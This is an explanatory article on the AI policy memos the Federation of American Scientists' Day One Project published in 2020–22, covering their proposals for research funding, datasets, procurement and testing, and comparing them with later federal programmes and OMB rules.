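# The Day One Project's early policy memos on artificial intelligence, 2020–22

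## What was the Day One Project, and what did it publish on AI in 2020–22?

The Day One Project is a programme of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington non-profit founded in 1945 and best known for its work on nuclear weapons. It helps people outside government turn their ideas into short policy memos specific enough for a federal agency to act on. The memos cover science and technology generally, from drug prices and patents to space strategy. About a dozen memos published between August 2020 and early 2022 concerned artificial intelligence. These proposed, among other things, new research institutes, shared data, rules for how agencies buy AI systems, and a regulator.

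Daniel Correa founded the Project in 2019, according to his profile at the Institute for Progress, a think tank on whose board he sits. He had earlier spent four years working on innovation policy in the Obama White House. In *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas*, a March 2024 post for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he recalled the original pitch as a set of 100 ideas that FAS could give the winner of the 2020 election, ready for the first day in office. A proposal that already names an agency and a sum is easier to adopt at the start of a presidential term than in its third year, because new appointees have no settled programmes yet and the president has a first budget to write. FAS did not know who would win, so it looked for ideas that either party could adopt.

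The Day One Project launched publicly in January 2020. *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality*, an account by Luminary Labs, a consultancy whose staff attended the launch, describes a first batch of 15 ideas and an open call for more. Selected contributors would spend 45 days developing their proposals with people experienced in policy, then pitch them to policymakers.

Philanthropies funded the Day One Project. In June 2021 the Federation of American Scientists' *About the Day One Project* page listed eight partners, including the Ford, Kavli, Kauffman and Moore foundations and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. InfluenceWatch, a critical watchdog site, counts more than 20 funders and stresses Schmidt Futures' early role; two Schmidt Futures executives spoke at the launch. Two of the four people who wrote one AI memo also worked there,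 and Schmidt himself chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which was advising Congress on many of the same questions. These ties matter for tracing the project's influence because ideas from Schmidt's circle could reach the government by more than one route.

### From idea to memo

Authors used the submission form to explain what the problem was, why it mattered and what the government should do about it. Staff and former officials then worked with them on the draft. By mid-2021 the Project had brought more than 250 veteran policymakers into its workshops, many of them off the record, and had run a technology accelerator in which 30-odd authors developed 18 proposals. Quentin Palfrey, the acting general counsel of the Commerce Department, spoke at the closing showcase about the general state of federal technology policy. One of the five proposals presented there, which FAS files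 under AI, was for a research cloud for studying disinformation.

Each finished memo has a summary, a section headed "Challenge and Opportunity", a plan of action, and usually a set of questions and answers. The earliest one on AI is typical in its argument. Harrus (2020), in *Leveraging Machine Learning To Reduce Cost & Burden of Reviewing Research Proposals*, proposed that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, use machine learning to screen out hopeless grant applications before human reviewers see them. The challenge was the cost of review, about $300 million a year at NSF alone. The plan was to run a pilot alongside ordinary review, present the results at a workshop, and then extend the system to other agencies. The cost figure is a rough estimate. No federal funder had published what review costs, so Harrus estimated from experience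 that it was $2,000 to $10,000 per proposal. For NSF's roughly 50,000 proposals a year, that comes to between $100 million and $500 million, and $300 million is the midpoint.

Authors answer objections in the questions at the end of their memos, which are often the most useful part. Jim Kurose, a former head of NSF's computing directorate, and Deborah Crawford, who had worked at the agency for 17 years, proposed AI institutes in *Advancing American AI through National Public-Private Partnerships for AI Research* (2020). They used the questions to concede that NSF already ran AI institutes and to explain that theirs would be larger and longer-lived. Fleischmann and Greenberg (2021), in *Fair Artificial Intelligence Research & Regulation (FAIRR) Bureau*, had to explain why an existing agency could not do the job.

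According to a disclaimer on the cover of the PDFs, the views are those of the authors, not of anyone at the Project or on its leadership council. Publication therefore did not mean that FAS endorsed a memo or adopted its proposals as policy.

The web pages are a less reliable record than the PDFs. In December 2020 Kurose and Crawford addressed "the next administration", but FAS has changed this to "the Biden-Harris Administration" on the memo's web page, which is still dated 21 December 2020. FAS made the same substitution in the FAIRR memo and in a memo on public datasets. The summaries otherwise match, so the change matters mainly for dating the memos. The dates on the PDFs and web pages can also differ by some weeks. *A National Program for Building Artificial Intelligence within Communities* (Delgado 2021) is dated January 2021 on the PDF's cover and 29 December 2020 on the web.

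### The AI memos

Four of the AI memos appeared around the transition. Three proposed the institutes, Delgado's community projects and the FAIRR Bureau. The fourth, *A National AI for Good Initiative* (Mitchell, Sun and colleagues, 2021), proposed shared public-interest datasets. It is the memo with two authors from Schmidt Futures, whose technology policy team, the Plaintext Group, also published it.

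Five more memos came out in June and July 2021, as the technology accelerator was finishing. *A National Framework for AI Procurement* (Zhang, Gordon and Jonsson, 2021) dealt with government purchasing. *Enabling Responsible U.S. Leadership on Global AI Regulation* (Abecassis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) urged the United States to invest in the international forums debating digital rules. *A National Cloud for Conducting Disinformation Research at Scale* (Savage, Martínez Pinto and colleagues, 2021) proposed the cloud for disinformation research.

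The other two memos from that summer are marginal to AI policy. In *Using AI and Virtual Reality/Augmented Reality to Deliver Tailored and Effective Jobs Training*, Hodes, Iliadis and Kejriwal (2021) proposed training fitted to each worker's background and needs, beginning with one to three pilot programmes in particular communities. The other memo was about "scalable heterogeneous computing", in which chip designers combine several specialised components in one system. They increasingly do this as the gains from shrinking transistors run out. To remedy scattered federal research on the subject, the memo proposed a manufacturing institute under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute's legal basis would be language already in the 2021 defence authorisation act.

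A piece on superconducting hardware often appears alongside these, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Publication Archive* lists it as an article with no Day One tag. In it, Jeffrey Shainline, a physicist at NIST, proposed hardware that combines silicon transistors, superconducting circuits and optical links to imitate how neurons work. A "focused research organisation", a time-limited team run like a start-up, would build it. Shainline expected a competitive product to take five years, too long for venture capital.

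Last, in early 2022, the Federation of American Scientists published *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, a paper about evaluating the AI systems that agencies buy to serve the public.

| Web date | Authors | Proposed action | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Aug 2020 | Harrus | Machine learning to screen out weak grant proposals | NSF (pilot) |
| 21 Dec 2020 | Kurose and Crawford | Ten research institutes, $10 million a year each for ten years | NSF, with industry |
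| 29 Dec 2020 | Delgado | Applied AI projects with community organisations, $28 million | NIST |
| 5 Jan 2021 | Fleischmann and Greenberg | FAIRR Bureau for AI research and regulation | New independent agency |
| 2 Feb 2021 | Mitchell and colleagues | Shared datasets, at least $100 million a year | White House AI office, with NSF |
| 2 Apr 2021 | Shainline (article, not a Day One memo) | Superconducting hardware for AI | Start-up-style research team |
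| 9 June 2021 | Zhang and colleagues | Standard framework for buying AI | Office of Federal Procurement Policy |
| 25 June 2021 | Abecassis and colleagues | Investment in multilateral forums on digital rules | The administration |
| 29 June 2021 | Savage and colleagues | One-year pilot of a cloud for disinformation research | Defense Department |
| 16 July 2021 | Not given in the FAS index | Institute for heterogeneous computing | NIST |
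| 29 July 2021 | Hodes and colleagues | AI and virtual reality for job training | The administration |
| 25 Oct 2021 | Day One Project | Technical hiring in general, not AI alone | Government-wide |
| Early 2022 | Not given in the FAS archive | AI testbed for systems that agencies buy | A designated federal testbed |

No known Day One memo from these years is about the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared federal supply of computing, data and tools for researchers. Mitchell and colleagues came closest, with a line about giving their researchers computing power through a "National Research Cloud". Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, had published the proposal for that cloud in March 2020. In the same month, the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) recommended a task force and a pilot for the NAIRR itself.

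No memo of the period deals specifically with hiring AI staff. The October 2021 memo in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) archive covers technical talent of all kinds. FAS's collection of AI items omits the job-training memo and includes one on a brain-research laboratory, so a title's absence from the collection is limited evidence that no such memo exists. But the monthly indexes for most of the period list no candidate either.

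### The policy the authors faced

President Trump had already signed Executive Order 13859 in February 2019. It told agencies to favour AI in their research budgets, open more federal data to researchers and take part in setting technical standards. Fleischmann and Greenberg counted five principles in the order. Two were about increasing AI capacity and two were about reducing regulation. The fifth was about public trust, but it included no mechanism for the transparency that informed trust would require. They based their case for a regulator on this omission.

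Executive Order 13960 followed on 3 December 2020, less than three weeks before the institutes memo. It covered the government's own civilian use of AI, setting out nine principles for what officials call trustworthy AI and requiring each agency to inventory its AI systems. Any later rule on how agencies use AI therefore has a precedent older than the procurement and testbed memos.

Congress then passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. According to *A Community-Centered Research Agenda for AI Innovation Policy*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, the legislation set up a National AI Initiative Office in the White House, gave NIST the job of developing frameworks and standards for AI, and required the Pentagon to ensure that the AI it buys was developed ethically. Within weeks, Mitchell and colleagues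 proposed putting the new office in charge of their datasets.

Just after the election, Vanian (2020) reported in *What a Biden-Harris administration means for artificial intelligence* that funding for non-military AI research had been a source of complaint under Trump. The budget for that research was nonetheless rising, from $1.118 billion in fiscal 2020 to $1.503 billion in fiscal 2021, according to Mitchell and colleagues.

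The NSCAI is the biggest complication in judging the memos' influence. Congress created it in 2018, and it had a staff, official standing and direct access to the committees that write defence bills. Its March 2020 recommendations, which included doubling non-defence AI research funding, came before any of the AI memos. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), released in January, already had chapters on technical talent in government and on "justified confidence" in AI systems, months before the Project's talent memo and a year before the testbed memo. Some memo authors openly drew on the commission's work. Kurose and Crawford cited its 2019 interim report and the bill that became the National AI Initiative Act.

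### What the Project claims, and how to check it

The Day One Project says on its website's front page, *Democratizing the policymaking process*, that it has "inspired over $2.6 billion in federal investment", along with eight federal initiatives and four executive actions, but it does not itemise them there. The largest item may be funding for ARPA-H, a health research agency. In a 2024 post, Correa credited a memo by Mike Stebbins and Geoff Ling with laying out the case for the agency, which had by then received over $2.5 billion. If the Project's total includes that money, one health memo accounts for nearly all of it.

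His other examples of success were focused research organisations, leaded aviation fuel and limits on non-compete clauses. None is an AI memo from 2020–22. In January 2021 the Project sent its proposals to the incoming administration, in answer to questions that Biden had put to his science adviser. The two proposals that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) singled out in its *Science in the Public Interest* post were also about health. By then FAS's president, Ali Nouri, had left to join the administration, which shows that FAS had a contact there but not what anyone did with an AI memo.

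"Inspired" can cover anything from supplying draft text to having had a similar thought earlier. Crediting a memo with a policy takes more:

- The memo came first. An idea already in a statute, an executive order or an NSCAI report when the memo appeared fails here, however closely the later policy follows it.
- The later text matches in its particulars, such as the agency, the sum, the mechanism or the wording. "More AI research" matches nearly everything published in 2020.
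- An official or an author documents a link, by citing the memo or describing how it reached the people who wrote the policy.

If a policy meets all three criteria, it counts as adopted at least partly because of the memo. If it meets only the first two, it resembles the memo, but the resemblance may come from a common source. An author's government job, before or after the memo, is a reason to look for a link but is not itself a link.

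The test probably undercounts the memos' influence. Much of the Project's work with officials was off the record, and advisers who copy a paragraph from a memo seldom cite it. Drafts may also have circulated before their publication dates. Where no link has surfaced, a memo may still have had influence that went undocumented.

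## How did the memos propose to pay for AI research, data and computing, and what was built?

Four of the Day One memos addressed a shortage of data, computing power and staff for AI research. Large technology companies held most of these, and universities, public agencies and community groups could not afford their own. The proposed totals, where given, ranged from $28 million over four years to $1 billion over ten. None of the four proposals appears to have become a federal programme in its original form. The government did pay for AI institutes and a shared national research resource, but both began outside the Day One Project.

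### Ten institutes for ten years

Kurose and Crawford called their plan the National Public-Private Partnership in AI (NPPP-AI). It would create ten institutes, each spending $10 million a year for ten years, for a total of $1 billion. Some would be "foundational" and work on long-term problems that companies mostly neglect, such as fair and trustworthy AI or robots that assist people. The others, called "translational", would adapt AI techniques for healthcare, education, farming or supply chains, and build large prototypes. Both kinds would also train students and retrain adults.

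Kurose and Crawford argued for ten years of funding because most existing grants paid for three or fewer faculty members for about three years. They thought this was far too short for people from different disciplines to work together properly, or for anyone to build serious infrastructure. A 2019 roadmap by the computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman had already called for national AI centres with decade-long funding at about the level they proposed. NSF's Science and Technology Centers also typically lasted ten years, on budgets of roughly $5 million a year that had barely changed for decades.

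Companies would help to pay, and their researchers would move back and forth between industry and the institutes. A hospital chain or carmaker that paid into a translational institute would get new products and a first look at the graduates. The case for paying into a foundational institute is much weaker, because a company's rivals would benefit from the research just as much. Kurose and Crawford appealed to American leadership in research that would power later products, and suggested that Congress might offer tax incentives.

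They did not say how government and industry would split the bill. This matters a good deal, because under an even split the government would have paid $5 million a year per institute, only slightly more than the going rate. NSF had launched its National AI Research Institutes in 2019, at about $20 million each over five years, and the memo names them as a model. NPPP-AI would scale them up "by an order of magnitude", which normally means tenfold. The memo's own numbers give less:

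| Measure | NPPP-AI | NSF institutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per institute, per year | $10 million | $4 million | 2.5 |
| Per institute, full term | $100 million | $20 million | 5 |
| Whole programme, against NSF's first seven institutes | $1 billion | $140 million | 7 |
| Whole programme, against 29 institutes (2025) | $1 billion | $580 million | 1.7 |
| All institutes, per year, against 29 institutes | $100 million | $116 million | 0.9 |

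The NSF totals assume $20 million for every institute and are consistent with the figure of "over $500 million" in Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), a post by a company that sells grant-writing software. Individual institutes would therefore have grown fivefold at most. The phrase better fits another of the memo's comparisons, with a $100 million wireless research programme that Kurose and Crawford described as one of the largest research partnerships between government and industry to date.

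Surprisingly, with all 29 institutes running at the standard rate, NSF and its partners would spend slightly more each year than NPPP-AI would have (last row). Funding many small institutes instead of ten large ones spreads the money over more subjects and universities, but it gives no single team the budget for expensive shared equipment, which was a large part of the plan's purpose.

NSF did not adopt the larger size the memo proposed. In a later round, NSF and its partners put $140 million into seven new institutes, or $20 million each. In July 2025 NSF, with Capital One and Intel, announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub connecting the network, so the institutes averaged slightly less than $20 million each. Even NSF's flagship Science and Technology Centers receive less than the memo's figure, as the three launched in August 2026 share $90 million over five years, or $6 million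 a year each.

Some institutes did get ten-year terms, though these were not guaranteed at the outset. Three of the five institutes in the 2025 round were first funded in 2020 and received a second award. In 2026 NSF renewed an MIT-led institute for AI and physics for five more years and raised its annual funding from $4 million to $4.98 million, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. That institute will receive about $45 million over the decade, less than half of what NPPP-AI would have given it.

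Renewal is competitive, and the original awards did not promise it. According to Granted, NSF declined to renew an institute for AI in weather and ocean science led by the University of Oklahoma. Its director, Amy McGovern, said the collaboration among its seven universities was "going to stop". Kurose and Crawford wanted to prevent this kind of loss. But a ten-year commitment made in 2021 would have fixed the institutes' themes before large language models changed the field. The two systems also differ less than they seem to, because the NSF centres that Kurose and Crawford took as a precedent have reviews partway through.

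The memo could not have led to the creation of the institutes, which predate it. Its distinctive proposals, the size and the guaranteed decade of funding, were not adopted. NSF's programme page cites the National Security Commission on AI, rather than the memo, in support of the institutes.

### Datasets for public problems

Mitchell and colleagues observed that a good dataset attracts researchers. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures, drew them into a competition to build the best image-recognition system. Companies have little reason to share large datasets after paying to assemble them. Mitchell and colleagues argued that if the government paid for data on energy demand, traffic or medical diagnosis, it could set a field's research agenda and attract talent to it.

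The proposed AI for Good initiative would include a prize competition to collect ideas for datasets. It would also place postdoctoral researchers in agencies that hold a lot of data, such as the Veterans Health Administration. An ombudsman would push agencies to release data they already owned, such as the Defense Department's tens of millions of tissue slides and samples, which pathologists could use if someone digitised and labelled them. Funding could also depend on whether a dataset represented the population fairly.

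The financing was the weak part of the proposal. The memo proposed taking at least $100 million a year from NSF's AI research budget for fiscal 2021, which it put at $868 million. NSF would have had to divert nearly 12% of that budget from other AI research, four months into the fiscal year, to a programme run by a White House office. The fiscal 2021 budget would also cover only one year, and the memo does not say where the second year's $100 million would come from.

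No federal initiative on this model seems to have followed. The closest efforts came from NSF more than five years later. In July 2026 it announced $83 million in awards for research data infrastructure, and a separate NSF programme is meant to get more use out of existing scientific datasets. Both share the memo's premise that data limits what AI can do, but the resemblance is too loose to credit the memo. They serve scientific research in general rather than a list of social problems, NSF runs them itself, and the $83 million is a single set of awards, not a yearly budget.

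### AI built with community organisations

Delgado was concerned with adoption. Hospitals, city governments and social services had heard about AI's failures and lacked the skills to judge whether a system would work for them. Delgado pointed to promising local projects, including one that helped New York City protect vulnerable tenants from abuse by landlords and another that helped a Pennsylvania county screen child-welfare calls. The proposed NIST programme would pay for more of these projects. An AI researcher and a practitioner, such as a doctor or administrator, would lead each one together, and the practitioner would keep running the system afterwards.

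Each project would cost $2 million a year, so three would cost $24 million over four years. Administration, at $1 million a year, would bring the total to $28 million. Delgado also writes of funding three projects "each year", which could mean three new ones annually, but the budget covers only three at a time.

NIST was chosen because the programme's lessons were meant to inform its guidance and standards. But three sites are a weak basis for a national standard. A system that works in one hospital may fail in another because the staff or patients differ, and the programme had no plan for repeating a project elsewhere. The programme is easier to justify as a way to learn how people use these systems. Delgado made this point when distinguishing it from data-science competitions, in which teams compete on the same dataset and nobody has to use the winning model.

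NIST does not appear to have set up the programme, which would have helped community organisations design their own tools. It later put a similar sum, $20 million, into two AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, but one is for manufacturing and the other for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Delgado and Karen Levy continued to make the case in *A Community-Centered Research Agenda for AI Innovation Policy*, which argues that defence contracts and NSF-funded training of future industry researchers subsidise the concentration of AI in a few firms.

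### A research cloud for disinformation

In the disinformation memo, Savage and colleagues asked the Defense Department to fund a one-year pilot of a secure cloud holding data on disinformation campaigns and the computing power to analyse it. Federally funded research centres that already worked for the department would govern the cloud, decide who got access, and recruit universities, companies, state and local governments and non-profits as partners. Savage and colleagues argued that research at this scale was otherwise possible only inside companies such as Facebook and Google, and that this biased the results.

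Within four months, some of the same authors had expanded the idea in *For a Decentralised Global Disinformation Research Cloud* (Savage, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a network of servers shared by Europe, the United States and Latin America. They warned against relying on the platforms, noting that Facebook had cut off researchers at New York University and had given academics only half of the interaction data it had promised. Yet their cloud would get its first data from a media-monitoring company and through subscriptions to the access points that Facebook and Twitter offered. A public cloud would have fixed the shortage of computing, but the platforms could still have withheld the data.

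There is no sign that the Defense Department ran the pilot, and federal policy has since turned against work on disinformation. In 2025 NSF announced that it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation or disinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech, as Tech Policy Press' *Fantasy Becomes Reality as Trump Takes Revenge on Disinformation Researchers* reported. That April, the State Department closed what remained of its office against foreign disinformation. NSF's rule does not bind the Pentagon, but a military-funded archive of Americans' online posts would have been an obvious target for the same objection. The memo's summary proposes only a governance team to address it.

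### The National AI Research Resource

The main federal response to the shortage was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Stanford proposed a national research cloud in March 2020, and 22 universities signed the proposal. The National AI Initiative Act then required a task force to work out whether such a resource was feasible and how to run it.

An early question was whether the government should rent computing or own it. Stanford's detailed blueprint, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), recommended renting first while testing ownership. NSF already subsidised researchers' use of commercial clouds and could expand those subsidies quickly, according to Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021). Meanwhile, a pilot would test whether public machines, run like the Energy Department's supercomputers, could meet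 the need in the long run. Academic and non-profit researchers would get access first.

The task force delivered its final report in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Most of this would buy computing, data and other resources, and $55 million to $65 million a year would pay for an organisation to operate the system.

The pilot that followed was much cheaper. NSF and other agencies launched it in January 2024, after an executive order from President Biden called for a pilot. It used existing machines, including six national supercomputers, two of them at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC 2024). Companies also contributed, and the pilot now has more than 25 private partners. Members of Congress from both parties had introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to establish the NAIRR in law. It did not pass, and supporters reintroduced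 it in 2025.

NSF went ahead through its own grant-making. In September 2025, under a different president, it published a solicitation for a permanent operator, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), with full proposals due the following February. The pilot was due to end in January 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*), but NSF kept it going. In September 2026 it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the new operations centre with the Texas centre.

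Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the award is $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force had set aside for the operator alone. The award pays for a single portal, training, user support and coordination. Federal, university and company providers still have to supply the computing. NSF announced other money the same summer, including $100 million for state and regional computing hubs and the $83 million for data systems. The three sums total $218 million, about half of one year's funding in the task force's budget. This comparison understates what researchers can use, because NSF's supercomputers have separate budgets. Even so, by late 2026 the NAIRR had a permanent operator but far less funding than its designers thought it needed.

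The Day One memos had no visible part in this. Stanford and the National Security Commission had already made their proposals when the first AI memo appeared. Kurose and Crawford listed cloud and data resources among the aims of their institutes but gave those resources no separate budget. The documented influence went from Stanford to the memos. Mitchell and colleagues counted on the cloud Stanford had proposed, and the memo on a global disinformation cloud states that its proposal drew on Stanford's work.

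### Can public computing keep up?

The NAIRR would be too small to matter if its aim were to let universities train models that rival the leading companies' best. Even the full $2.6 billion would not have been enough for that, and the actual budget is far below it. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites a Stanford count in which companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025.

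Klosowski replies that universities and hospitals have a different job. They know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and they can check whether a model works outside where its developers built it. A hospital may have years of records on a rare condition and good reasons not to send them elsewhere, so Klosowski wants public money to go to projects that let institutions pool computing and learn from each other's data without giving up control of it. Such work needs far less computing than training a leading model, and it is close to what Delgado proposed in 2020.

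The pilot's record partly supports the reply. NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024, and Bruch gives about 900 research teams and educators, across all 50 states. Those figures show that many researchers wanted the help, but not what they found with it or how many would have managed without it. The NAIRR also has a problem raised in the disinformation paper. It depends partly on technology companies for its supply, which makes it an awkward base for research that those companies might not like. More public computing of its own would reduce this problem.

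## How did the memos want agencies to buy, test and use AI, and what do agencies do now?

Three Day One memos covered the government's own use of AI. One proposed making vendors disclose how a system worked before an agency bought it. Another proposed a federal facility to test such systems, and the earliest proposed using machine learning to screen NSF's grant applications. Federal rules now require much of the disclosure and testing the memos proposed, at least for systems with serious effects on people. But Congress had ordered guidance on the subject before the memos on buying and testing appeared, and agencies still do most of the testing themselves.

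### What vendors would have to disclose

Zhang and colleagues, then students at Stanford, knew of no American framework for buying AI. They wanted the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to require one for any contract that relied even partly on an AI model. Federal agencies must follow OMB's memoranda. The students chose purchasing because most high-risk AI in public use already went through a procurement review.

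They were less definite about who would do the vetting. The procurement office could do it for all agencies, or each agency could apply the framework itself. They also suggested the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is an odd choice because it works for Congress and audits agencies' purchases.

The memo's appendix lists five groups of disclosures:

- **Model specification:** the type of model, its task and possible uses and, where appropriate, a way for auditors to send it test cases.
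- **Datasets:** the size, features and known limits of the data, a sample of it, and whether the people in it had consented.
- **Metrics:** accuracy and error rates, overall and for different groups of people.
- **Quality monitoring:** how the vendor would keep checking the system, with a formal re-evaluation every three, six or twelve months.
- **Team profile:** the make-up of the development team by age, gender and race.

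Much of this comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document stating an AI model's intended use, training data, measured performance and limits. To show why the data matters, Zhang and colleagues gave the example of a collection of 80 million images that MIT had released years before researchers found racist labels in it in 2020. An agency that knew which of its systems had been trained on those images could have checked those systems.

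The team profile is harder to defend, because a buyer can learn very little about whether a product works from the ages and races of its developers. Zhang and colleagues cited psychological research suggesting that diverse teams notice more bias. They said the profile should only prompt a closer look, not rule out a purchase.

The memos called for monitoring on the grounds that AI applications keep learning after deployment. Many don't, because the vendor stops training the model before selling it. Regular checks are still useful, because a model that no longer learns can perform worse when the people it is applied to change.

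The memo proposes that agencies create permanent oversight posts to run all this, filled by people who understand AI and have experience in diversity, equity and inclusion. It cites a precedent from 2020, when the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, hired two companies under a $9.9 million contract to help with machine learning in regulatory reviews.

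A framework tied to contracts also doesn't cover tools that agencies build themselves. For example, one tool in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy* sorts grant proposals by budget area. NSF built it by further training BERT, a freely available language model, on its own past proposals, so there is no vendor to fill in the form.

### Buying without a pass mark

The framework would set no fairness thresholds. Suppose a state-level office of a federal benefits programme wants to buy a tool that flags applications as probably ineligible, so that staff can check them first. The vendor reports these results for two groups of 1,000 applicants:

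| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 800 | 500 |
| Ineligible applicants | 200 | 500 |
| Eligible people wrongly flagged (10%) | 80 | 50 |
| Ineligible people missed (30%) | 60 | 150 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 80% |

The appendix suggests comparing both accuracy and error rates across groups. This imaginary tool has the same error rates for both groups, but its accuracy is six points lower for Group B because more of that group's applicants are ineligible and the tool is worse at identifying ineligible people than eligible ones. A rule that allowed a gap of no more than five points would reject the tool on accuracy but accept it on error rates.

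The buyer could use these figures to compare rival bids, ask for improvements or write a limit into the contract. But the buyer could not say that the tool had failed, because the framework does not define failure. Federal agencies have to judge bids on the criteria they announced when inviting them, so an official who became uneasy about the six-point gap only after reading the disclosures would be in a weak position.

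Zhang and colleagues replied that measurements taken at purchase cannot by themselves guarantee fairness later on, so they added information about the developers and continued monitoring. They also accepted that some fields might need their own criteria. The first point is a good argument against relying on thresholds alone, but not against having any. The example above suggests a better defence of their position, which is that no single national threshold would suit every system. The agency would still have to choose its own measure and limit before inviting bids, and the memo does not recommend this.

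### A testbed at NIST

A buyer using the procurement framework would depend heavily on what the vendor reported. Tina Huang, who worked on policy at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, proposed in January 2022 that government specialists do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists published her memo through an accelerator it ran with the Institute for Progress.

Huang illustrated the need with federally approved medical devices that detect a collapsed lung. They were highly accurate at one clinical site but less accurate at a second, because the patients were different. Even accurate figures from a vendor can therefore give the next buyer the wrong idea of how well a device will work.

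The testbed would sit at NIST and cover AI that agencies buy to serve the public, from simple rule-based programs to models that learn from data. For each model, the agency would submit an information packet. For the benefits tool, the agency would name the designer, state the purpose, describe where the training data came from, list the groups of people affected, and identify any proxy the model uses for success. The proxy could matter a good deal here because, if the vendor trained the tool on past caseworkers' decisions, the tool has learned to predict what caseworkers did, including their mistakes, rather than who was eligible.

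A team that might include lawyers, economists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists would then design tests specific to this tool. Huang rejected a uniform test because systems differ too much in their uses and effects. The team might run the tool on files from a second office, as the lung example suggests, or try to corrupt its training data. Its final "report card" would give the methods and results, the ways the tool could malfunction, the consequences for different groups, and advice on monitoring.

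GSA already had an AI Centre of Excellence that helped agencies adopt AI. The centre would supply experts to the testbed, which would help the centre find systems that worked.

Huang did not say what would happen after a bad report card. If the agency can buy the system anyway, the testbed is an advisory service, and its influence depends on whether anyone outside the agency sees the report. Letting a bad report block the purchase would make NIST a regulator, a role it has generally avoided. Huang also gave no cost, staff size or deadline for each evaluation. These are serious gaps because the testbed would have to design every test from scratch. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, so the queue could be long even if only a small share needed testing.

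### The rules that followed

When Zhang and colleagues wrote their memo, the AI in Government Act, signed in December 2020, already required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies acquire and use AI, including how to find and reduce bias. OMB was slow to do so, and the memo in effect proposed what the guidance should contain.

Congress passed two more laws in 2022. The AI Training Act, signed in October, requires OMB to provide AI training for federal purchasing staff. This falls short of the permanent specialists Zhang and colleagues wanted, because it trains existing officials. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in December as part of the defence authorisation act, told OMB to make sure AI contracts protect privacy, civil liberties and government data. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing a system's risks.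 Congress had also ordered this framework before either memo appeared.

OMB issued its main rules in 2024. Memorandum M-24-10, released in March, required agencies to assess and test AI that affected people's rights or safety, to monitor it afterwards, and to stop using it if they could not meet the requirements. It recommended model cards as a way to get information from vendors. M-24-18, released that autumn, covered contracts in more detail.

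The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025 but kept much of their structure. M-25-21 merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI, which still needs testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. It drops the separate requirement to check for significant performance differences between demographic groups. M-25-22, on purchasing, gives more emphasis to competition between vendors, American products and control of government data.

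In December 2025 OMB added guidance on language models, M-26-04, which tells agencies to buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to ask vendors for cards describing the model, system or data. Model cards thus remain in federal guidance after a change of administration, though partly for a purpose very different from the one Zhang and colleagues had in mind. The executive order behind the guidance names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of federal AI, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted experience in it to be a qualification for oversight staff.

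| | Procurement framework (2021) | AI testbed (2022) | OMB rules since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | A central office or each agency | NIST specialists, with GSA | The agency using the system |
| Documents | Five groups of disclosures | Information packet and report card | Impact assessment; model, system or data cards for language models |
| After purchase | Formal review every 3 to 12 months | Advice on monitoring | Continued monitoring |
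| Consequence of failure | Not stated | Not stated | Agency must stop using a high-impact system without the required safeguards, unless it grants a waiver |

Under the current rules, the benefits tool would count as high-impact if its output were a main basis for deciding claims. The agency would have to test it and could not ignore missing safeguards. OMB sets no numerical limit on the gap between Groups A and B, so the agency would decide how large a gap to accept, as it would have in 2021.

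The procurement memo therefore resembles later policy, but there is no sign that it caused that policy. An earlier statute required OMB to write guidance, and model cards came from a widely read research paper. The Day One Project also returned to AI procurement from 2023 on, so even a documented link between the Project and OMB would not necessarily involve this memo.

Agencies do less in practice than the rules suggest. In January 2026 GAO reported that the agencies it examined, including the Defense Department, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Outsiders can learn little from the public inventories, which Executive Order 13960 first required in 2020. NSF's web inventory, updated in December 2025, lists 17 uses, of which two are fully deployed, four are pilots and eleven are still in development or acquisition. The entry for the budget classifier describes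 how staff tested it on a fifth of the data, which they had held back from training, but does not include the result, as a model card would have required.

### Who tests AI for the government?

The nearest thing to Huang's testbed is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which develops ways to measure what leading models can do and how secure they are. NIST set it up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, out of concern about the most advanced models, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

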